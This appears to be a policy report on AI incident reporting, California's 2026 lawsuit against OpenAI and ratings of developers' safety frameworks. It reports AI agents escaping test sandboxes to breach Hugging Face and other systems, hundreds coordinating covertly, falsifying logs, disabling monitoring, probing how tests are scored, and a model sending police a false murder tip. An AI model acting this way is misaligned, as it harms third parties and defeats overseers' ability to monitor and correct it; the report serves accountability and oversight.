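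Little is known about how members use the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and hacking. The report credited the sharing with concrete safety improvements but gave no numbers or examples of a company preventing an incident because of a warning. A yearly count of warnings sent and fixes that followed would reveal much more without exposing secrets.

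xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to the Forum, although it plans a trial with other frontier companies. The agreement also isn't a substitute for telling the public or a government, because members share the information with one another in confidence. Nor is it clear whether it covers a model that hides mistakes from its users, which may not fit any of the three categories.

### Near misses and confidential reports

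A 1974 plane crash shows why near misses are worth collecting. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

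The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. NASA began receiving the reports in 1976, so that pilots would not have to report to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. AI companies could benefit from a similar system. If one developer's agent finds a way out of a widely used test environment, other developers need to know before their own agents find it.

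Denmark's experience suggests that confidentiality can increase the number of reports. In 2001 the country changed its law to offer confidentiality and protection from punishment to aviation staff who reported mistakes. Air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality was not the only cause. The increase probably reflects greater willingness to report much more than a rise in mistakes.

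The Forum wants companies to share near misses mainly on a voluntary basis, because too many compulsory reports could obscure the important ones and discourage early warnings. GovAI wants legal reporting duties to cover near misses. The choice is easier inside a company, where staff should record every near miss because a Grade 4 event takes little effort to log and a series of them may show that a safeguard is close to failing. For reports to the government, a duty limited to the most serious near misses, such as an agent reaching an outside system without doing damage, would address much of the Forum's objection.

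### Protection from liability

The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. That fear is reasonable, but the Forum represents companies that would benefit from legal protection. People harmed by a model may also need its developer's records to prove their case, and a company with full immunity would have less reason to prevent harm.

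A good compromise is to protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes. Under a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, courts cannot use a company's report as evidence, but people who sue the company can still obtain its ordinary records. Aviation's protection has limits too. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

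The case for protection is strongest for near misses, which nobody might otherwise learn about, and for first notices, which a company may file while still unsure of the facts. Protection should depend on prompt and honest reporting, and it should not stop an injured person from claiming compensation.

The Forum also objects to rules under which sharing information with other companies can trigger a duty to report to the government. A developer should be able to discuss a suspicion with its peers without creating such a duty, but if the event is serious enough to report, the developer should still have to report it, even after sharing it with them.

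### Protection for employees

The first person to notice a failure may be an engineer whose manager would prefer to keep it quiet. OpenAI's (2026) policy on raising concerns, published in January, prohibits retaliation, provides a 24-hour anonymous reporting line and recognises employees' right to contact government agencies, including California's Attorney General. Some concerns may also go to the board's audit committee.

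Employees have much less freedom to tell anyone else. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. Companies have good reason to stop staff from publishing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But an employee who loses an internal appeal over an incident could break the policy by taking confidential evidence to a journalist or an outside safety researcher.

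SB 53 adds legal protection mainly for employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies. Anyone at OpenAI can flag a misaligned model, but a sales engineer who does so may fall outside SB 53's protection. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law, and an agent can escape from a test without anyone breaking one.

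A company can close much of this gap itself by protecting every employee and contractor who reports a concern in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. It can also name an outside body, such as an evaluator already bound by confidentiality, that staff may take a case to if the company decides not to disclose it.

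## How incident reporting worked in 2026

California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, but the public learned about that year's main incidents from victims, journalists and the developers' own announcements. Companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

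### The main cases

The table shows when each event happened, when the developer learned of it and when other people found out. A dash means there is no firm date. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and the last row comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Victim or government learned of it | Public disclosure | First to disclose |
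|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack itself | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI models access an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | – |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From about late April | On or after 23 July | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
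| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | July | 28 September | 7 October | – | – |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | – | – | – | Before 16 September | Reuters |
| Oldest case in OpenAI's first misalignment reports | October 2025 | – | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | – | – | 25 September | OpenAI |

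OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment it believed was isolated, but the models got into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported. Hugging Face found that the intrusion reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

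California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Meta disclosed a misalignment incident months after it happened, The Indian Express reported.

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

When months pass between an incident and its disclosure, the developer may have failed to notice the incident, which better monitoring would fix, or may have noticed it and kept quiet, which a reporting deadline would fix. In some cases, the dates are good enough to tell which happened.

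| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to notice or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack | 1 day to OpenAI's announcement |
| Medicare portal | Probably at least 32 days | Probably at most 52 days to the Australian government |
| Anthropic's three breaches | About three months for the earliest | At most 7 days to the public |
| False murder tip | 59 to 89 days, depending on the date in July | 9 days to the police |
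| Outside chatbot | At most 5 days for both stages together | |

Anthropic took more than three months to disclose the three breaches, almost entirely because it was slow to detect them. It published its findings a week after it started looking, so a rule requiring a report within 48 hours of discovery would have saved at most five days. The rule would also have made little difference to the false tip, bringing the notice to police forward by only a week.

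The delay in the Medicare case is harder to divide between detection and reporting. The access happened on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. If OpenAI knew of no escapes until it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, the first 32 days were slow detection. Its staff may have spent the other 52 days searching old records, confirming what they had found, or withholding it. The date an employee first connected the access to an OpenAI model would show when detection ended.

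Two of OpenAI's other cases look more like slow disclosure. Company officials reportedly chose not to disclose the German wiki case, and OpenAI may have held back the case from October 2025 so that it could publish several together.

OpenAI's one-day turnaround on the Hugging Face attack deserves less credit than it might seem, because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's disclosure of the outside chatbot case within five days is better evidence that a developer can report quickly, though several state governments were already investigating the company by then.

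### What the August reports added

On 21 July, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" in which its AI had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's servers, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 26 August, 36 days later, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published the findings of their own investigation.

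The August reports described a much larger and more organised event. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also acknowledged that the agents had compromised parts of its research infrastructure. A single agent's escape might be explained by one gap in one test environment, but the fact that hundreds of agents worked together for two and a half days without anyone stopping them also points to a failure of monitoring.

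The reports also differed on why the agents did it. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they wanted the answers to the hacking test. To METR, they seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, and less in stealing the answers. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. A developer can store answers where agents cannot reach them, but if agents want to understand how they are being graded, almost any test could lead them to look for that information.

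The investigators also could not settle the agents' motive. They had to infer it from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the behaviour. Falsified activity logs made the main record of the attack partly unreliable. Because the investigation covered only one attack, it cannot establish how many others took place. Readers also have to allow for the pressure that METR and Redwood felt as invited investigators.

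### States start asking questions

Several US states tried to get the missing information directly from OpenAI. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that called on the company to be more open about the attack. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, the coalition believed that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states. Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, and announced it on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

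California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued 47 days later.

Subpoenas are a poor substitute for routine reports because officials can only ask about an incident they already know about. In this case, they knew because the victim had spoken up.

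### California's lawsuit

Bonta filed the suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim direct knowledge. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two laws.

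The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without authorisation.

The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. A typical example might be a factory that pollutes a river. California argues that OpenAI's testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to potential harm that outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

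Neither claim requires the state to prove a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, so Bonta can use general laws on business conduct and nuisance to pursue an attack that the Office of Emergency Services considers below SB 53's reporting threshold.

The main factual allegations are these:

- OpenAI knew that its experimental models could behave destructively and deceptively, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them.
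- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.
- It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.
- Its agents also reached databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In another attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
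- It told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

The allegation about removing safeguards is weak by itself, because a sound evaluation includes testing without them. Such testing is dangerous only if the test environment cannot contain the model, so this allegation depends on the others.

The allegation that OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim is much stronger, partly because the state attributes it to OpenAI's own account. A company that is closely watching hundreds of agents should not need an outsider to tell it that they have been attacking someone for two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the attack.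 If that is right, the agents averaged about five a minute, which is too fast for a person to review one by one but should have been easy for an automated alarm to detect. According to the same summary, the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, so the state has to rely heavily on the harm a future incident could cause. The state also alleges that OpenAI disrupted local organisations and services, interfering with Californians' use of their property.

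### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to having lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of the incidents.

The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret because the paragraph of the complaint that gives it does not explain what counts as losing control, over what period OpenAI counted, or whether an attack by 700 agents is one incident or many. Descriptions of the figure also vary. Bonta's statement to the press called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office also used the phrase "at least 80 cyber incidents", as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*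 noted. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's agents had attacked 80 companies, but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been an agent reaching a website it was not supposed to visit.

The figure of 27 has a similar problem, because one public report can describe several related events and several reports can describe the same one. Subtracting 27 from 80 therefore may not give the number of unpublished incidents. Finding that number would require OpenAI's list of incidents with the published ones marked.

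The state says it has asked for more detail and not received it. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some security incidents only in general terms. If the accusation is true, OpenAI may be partly responsible for the lack of a clear definition. A court can check the accusation fairly easily by comparing what the state asked for with what the company handed over.

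### What the state wants

California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money or property, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two companies.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once for each company:

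80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI would hardly notice that sum. If the court instead found that the two companies had each misled a million customers, and counted each customer separately:

1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion

An order on how OpenAI must contain and monitor its tests could affect the company more than any penalty, because it would apply to work that customers never see.

### OpenAI's reply

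OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and deal with misaligned behaviour. He cited its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned and published, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and its new framework for handling misalignment. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, he added, and would continue to do so (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

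Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems and Anthropic took longer to notice. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may be only the first defendant. But even if all developers share the problem, that doesn't answer the claims that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions and withheld information from investigators. Most of the steps Pusateri listed came after the attack, while the state's case is largely about what OpenAI did and said before it.

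Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

The lawsuit may affect how willing companies are to publish. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company lawyer could take this as a reason to publish less. But the state also complains about what OpenAI did not disclose, and argues that the true extent of its violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency, so staying silent would also have carried a legal risk.

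### Comparing companies by their disclosures

OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than most of its rivals, which could mean that its models misbehave more, that it looks harder or that it is more honest. The number of public cases is the product of three things:

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose that company A has 100 incidents, detects 80 of them and publishes 27. Company B has 600, detects 30 and also publishes 27. The public sees the same number from both. Company B is more open about the incidents it detects, publishing 90% of them compared with company A's 34%, but it has six times as many incidents and misses 95% of them.

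The companies also count different things. Anthropic's figure of three is the number of organisations that its models breached during hacking tests. OpenAI's figure of 27 is, according to the state, the number of losses of control. Neither figure includes most of the tens of thousands of bypassed guardrails that the two companies were reportedly investigating, so ranking companies by their published cases is of very little use.

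A few kinds of data would help to separate the explanations:

| Possible reason for a higher count | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More incidents | Incidents per thousand agent runs, using one definition and comparable kinds of test |
| Better detection | The share of deliberately staged incidents that the monitoring system catches, and the usual time from event to discovery |
| Greater openness | The share of confirmed incidents that the company publishes, checked by an outsider with access to the full list |

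The second row is the hardest to fill, because a company cannot count the incidents it has missed. Staged incidents help, but they test only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to stage. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and they solve it by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. A developer could do the same by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose that the first team finds 40 incidents, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists:

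estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together, the two teams have found 50 different incidents, so the estimate suggests that both missed about 10 others. The method assumes that the teams search independently. If both rely on the same monitoring software, they will tend to find and miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low. An incident that an agent has erased from the records will not appear on either list, so the developer also needs evidence from elsewhere, such as network logs that the agents cannot change or complaints from the people whose systems they entered.

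An outside evaluator could run the same search at several companies. If METR repeats its joint assessment of four developers, for example, it could apply one definition of an incident to a sample of each developer's agent records. A company that found many incidents would then look bad only if the evaluator found fewer at its rivals.

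## Scoring a company's policy

Comparing the safety policies of a dozen developers means reading more than a hundred pages, so many people rely on outside groups that grade the policies and publish a total score. The score depends on which practices the raters looked for, how much weight they gave each one and how they interpreted ambiguous sentences. Anyone who relies on it needs to understand how those choices affected the result.

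### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues' study for SaferAI is worth examining in detail because the researchers published their reasons for every grade. In the latest version, revised in 2026, total scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

The researchers began with 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion lists what the framework should contain. The researchers expected low scores because the criteria describe an ideal rather than current practice.

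The researchers sorted the criteria into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. They weighted the criteria within each group by their own judgement of what matters most.

They then searched each framework for the relevant passage and quoted it beside the grade. They ignored system cards and research papers, partly because a system card may describe something a company did once and never promised to repeat. If they found no relevant passage, the company scored 0%.

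The grades run from 0% for no mention to 100% for a complete and exemplary commitment. A bare acknowledgement earns 10%, a partial commitment with little detail earns 25%, and a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps earns 50%. The other grades are 75% and 90%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

The total is a weighted average, with a few exceptions. For example, a high score for outside verification of security can replace a lower score for the company's own description of its measures. One researcher graded the first three groups and another graded governance. Two more checked that the grading was consistent across companies.

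A company that adopted the highest-scoring existing practice on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

### The scores on publication, incidents and security

| Developer | Total | Publishing evaluation results | Incident procedures | Security measures | Security goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 77% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 64% | 25% | 40% | 5% |
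| G42 | 24% | 21% | 50% | 34% | 45% |
| Meta | 21% | 21% | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 43% | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 64% | 0% | 49% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 25% | 74% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 43% | 75% | 30% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | 0% | 19% | 13% |

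A single score for "security" would be misleading because different companies lead in the last two columns. Amazon leads on measures because it spends nearly three pages describing its encryption, access controls and monitoring, while Google DeepMind leads on goals because it uses RAND's security levels.

The incident column covers what a company plans to do when something goes wrong. NVIDIA leads partly because it promises regular safety drills. None of the 65 criteria addresses how soon a company will tell a government about an incident. The closest criterion is about sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42 score 90% on it, while OpenAI and Microsoft score 10%.

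These criteria and two others on how openly a company describes its risks and governance make up only about 10% of the total, so a company could do well overall with poor commitments on all three subjects.

### Reworking one score

Amazon's 21% for publishing evaluation results is a weighted average of two grades. Sharing results with the public and other relevant parties counts for 85% of the score, and Amazon got 25% on it. Letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference counts for the other 15%, and every company, including Amazon, got 0% on it.

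(0.85 × 25%) + (0.15 × 0%) = 21.25%, which rounds to 21%

Amazon promised to publish "information about" its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. Stelling and colleagues wanted it to publish all the results and to notify the authorities if a model crossed a threshold. That is a reasonable basis for a low grade, but it is odd that Google DeepMind scored 50% for sharing results when it only aims to inform governments in some circumstances and does not commit to publishing results. A rater could fairly give Amazon 50% too.

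| Change | Calculation | Amazon's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 × 25% + 0.15 × 0% | 21% |
| Both parts count equally | 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 0% | 12.5% |
| Only sharing counts | 1 × 25% | 25% |
| More generous grade for sharing | 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 0% | 42.5% |

The score for publishing results can therefore double, or fall by nearly half, even if Amazon's policy stays the same. This score makes up only 1.25% of the total, so doubling it would add about a quarter of a percentage point, and Amazon's total would still be 18%.

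Readers can find some grading mistakes only when raters publish their reasoning. The researchers criticised Amazon for leaving out nuclear and radiological risks, although they noted in the same explanation that its framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Coverage of known risks counts for 5% of the total, so if correcting the mistake raised that grade from 25% to 50%, Amazon's total would rise to about 19%. The grade might stay the same, since Amazon also left out persuasion and loss of control.

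### Two broader indices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. An independent expert panel assigns the grades. The institute also surveys the companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of them took part for the first time in the previous edition. A survey can uncover practices that a company has never published, but outsiders may be unable to check the answers.

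The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The letter grades are coarser than the scores. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C, although OpenAI was only 0.02 points short of a C+, the grade Anthropic received. Companies did best on information sharing, where grades ran from B+ to D-. The best grade on existential safety was D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

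*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures only how much companies disclose about their models and the effects of using them. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

| | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Stanford CRFM |
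|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Version revised in 2026 | Summer 2026 | December 2025 |
| Subject | Risk management in safety frameworks | Safety practices in general | Disclosure about models |
| Promises or conduct | Promises | Both | Conduct, but only disclosure |
| Highest | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24% | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C | IBM 95 |
| Lowest | Cohere 8% | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all F | xAI and Midjourney 14 |

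IBM's result shows how much a score depends on what is measured. IBM scores highest on disclosure, with 95, although in December 2025 it still had no framework for severe risks. Readers would learn little from that score about what IBM would do about a dangerous model.

The raters also disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it commits to more specific work on how models could cause harm and on monitoring them after release, whereas Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Two ratings based on more than a framework's wording put Google DeepMind ahead. The Future of Life Institute ranks it third and Meta fourth, and the scorecard AI Lab Watch gave it 20% and Meta 5%.

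Each rating applies to a particular point in time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that between two editions of the institute's index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The article appeared on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C does not take that attack into account. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

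### Good wording and poor practice

A company can earn a high score for a promise it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75%, the joint highest score, for its commitment to report publicly on its risks. They noted that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. Stanford's index, which measures what companies have disclosed, ranked xAI joint last.

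A company with strong internal practices may also score poorly because it writes little about them. Even a promise the company keeps may not achieve much. For example, a company can score well for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model never reaches it, or promise an outside audit but choose an unqualified auditor.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge all these problems. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document in public, and that detailed promises expose a company to liability because they are partly meant to hold it accountable. In their view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They add that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company that is modest about its practices from a careless one.

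The reply is convincing if readers treat the score as a measure of how firmly a company has committed to its policy. It doesn't justify treating a company with 34% as twice as safe as one with 17%. The broader indices have the same limit, and eWeek cautions that the institute's scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

A promise is also easier to make if a company never expects to have to keep it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models can write ambitious documents because they face less pressure to carry them out.

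### Weights and the rater's judgement

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on how much governance counts. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%. If governance made up 15% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three groups shared the difference equally, OpenAI would lead 33.0% to 32.3%.

The ranking changes much more for someone who cares only about the three commitments. A simple average of the scores for publishing results, incident procedures and security measures moves NVIDIA from joint eighth to second and Meta from fourth to tenth. Weighting the three equally is also a judgement, so this isn't the correct ranking either.

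Some pairs of companies rank in the same order however the four groups are weighted. Anthropic scored higher than Cohere in every group, so no weighting could put Cohere ahead. If each of two companies leads in at least one group, their order depends on the weights and is therefore doubtful.

The grades involve judgement too. Microsoft earned part of its 64% for publishing results because it seemed to share details of its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, but it scored only 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable raters could disagree, so they publish the scoring weights, quotations and reasons to let readers recalculate the scores. They argue that ratings with different subjects complement each other. This holds for Meta and Google DeepMind, whose order differs between ratings because Meta has the more specific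 document and Google DeepMind the better record on other measures.

### Writing to the criteria

A company that knows the criteria can write its policy to match them. It could copy the best passages from other frameworks in an afternoon and score 54%, triple the median, but doing what those passages describe would take much longer.

Companies respond to ratings. All eight developers in both of the first two editions of Stanford's index improved, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. This is mostly a success for an index of disclosure, because a company that publishes more to score higher has still published more. Adding a sentence to a safety framework, however, does not immediately change what the company does about safety.

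Stelling and colleagues mark down optional wording and give credit for outside audits, which can check whether a company does what it wrote. They also compare versions of a policy. In February 2025, for instance, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so, and its score fell.

Stanford's researchers added indicators to their test for the 2025 edition and made several existing ones stricter, and the average score fell from 58 to 40 (Stanford University, 2025). *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents the fall as a decline in openness. Some of it may be, but a harder test with a different set of companies would lower the average even if no company had become more secretive. SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that readers can compare scores over time, though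 this also gives companies longer to learn what earns marks.

Links between raters and companies also matter. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third in SaferAI's own study. SaferAI disclosed this, and readers can check the passages it quoted from G42, but the company plainly had the advantage of knowing what the raters wanted. One of the Stanford researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had settled all the scores before then and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

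### A checklist for the three commitments

Readers can avoid some of these problems by asking a few questions and checking what a company does as well as what it writes. Public documents should answer every question below, so a missing answer counts as a fail. It is better not to add up the passes, because publishing a system card promptly can't make up for weak security. The examples are invented unless they name a company.

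| Commitment | Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Has the company said when it will publish, and for which models? | "We will publish results before any outside user gets access, including in a public preview." | Meta's framework: "We also plan to continue sharing relevant information" |
| Publishing results | Did it publish on time for its latest model? | The model and its system card have the same release date. | xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. |
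| Publishing results | Can a reader see how the company reached its conclusion? | The report gives the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the score that would have caused concern. | "Extensive testing found no significant risk." |
| Publishing results | Can outside evaluators publish without approval? | Anthropic cannot veto its embedded METR team's findings, and METR may object publicly to redactions. | Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need its approval to publish. |
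| Reporting incidents | Will the company report serious failures that harmed nobody? | "We will report any theft of weights and any unauthorised entry into an outside system." | "We will report incidents where appropriate." |
| Reporting incidents | Has it named a recipient, a deadline and the event that starts the clock? | "We will tell the state and the affected organisation within 72 hours of first suspecting our model." | "We may notify the relevant authorities." |
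| Reporting incidents | Do its past reports separate slow detection from slow disclosure? | "The model entered the system on 1 March. We noticed on 4 March and told the owner on 5 March." | "We recently identified and resolved an issue." |
| Protecting weights | Has the company said which attackers it intends to stop? | "Our security should stop criminal groups and employees with access to the weights." | OpenAI's framework calls for "appropriate security controls". |
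| Protecting weights | Must the security be in place before a model becomes dangerous? | "We will stop training before a model reaches the threshold unless it has SL3 protection." | "We will strengthen security as our models improve." |
| Protecting weights | Has an outsider tested the security, and against what? | "In June, a named firm tried to steal weights using an employee's login. We have fixed both weaknesses it found." | "Our security is independently audited." |
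| All three | Can a reader see how the promises have changed? | Every old version is online, with a dated reason for each change. | Only the current version is online. |

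## What holds a company to its published policy

A company can change a safety policy it wrote itself, and it has the most reason to do so when keeping a promise is about to harm its interests. The best-documented example is from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

### The withdrawn pause pledge

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such requirement.

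The pledge always had an escape clause, which widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy onwards, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the pledge was binding.

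Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that it might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund report that another reason was the incentive the old policy gave Anthropic not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

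Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause pledge would have brought heavy public scrutiny, while a Risk Report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway probably would not. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

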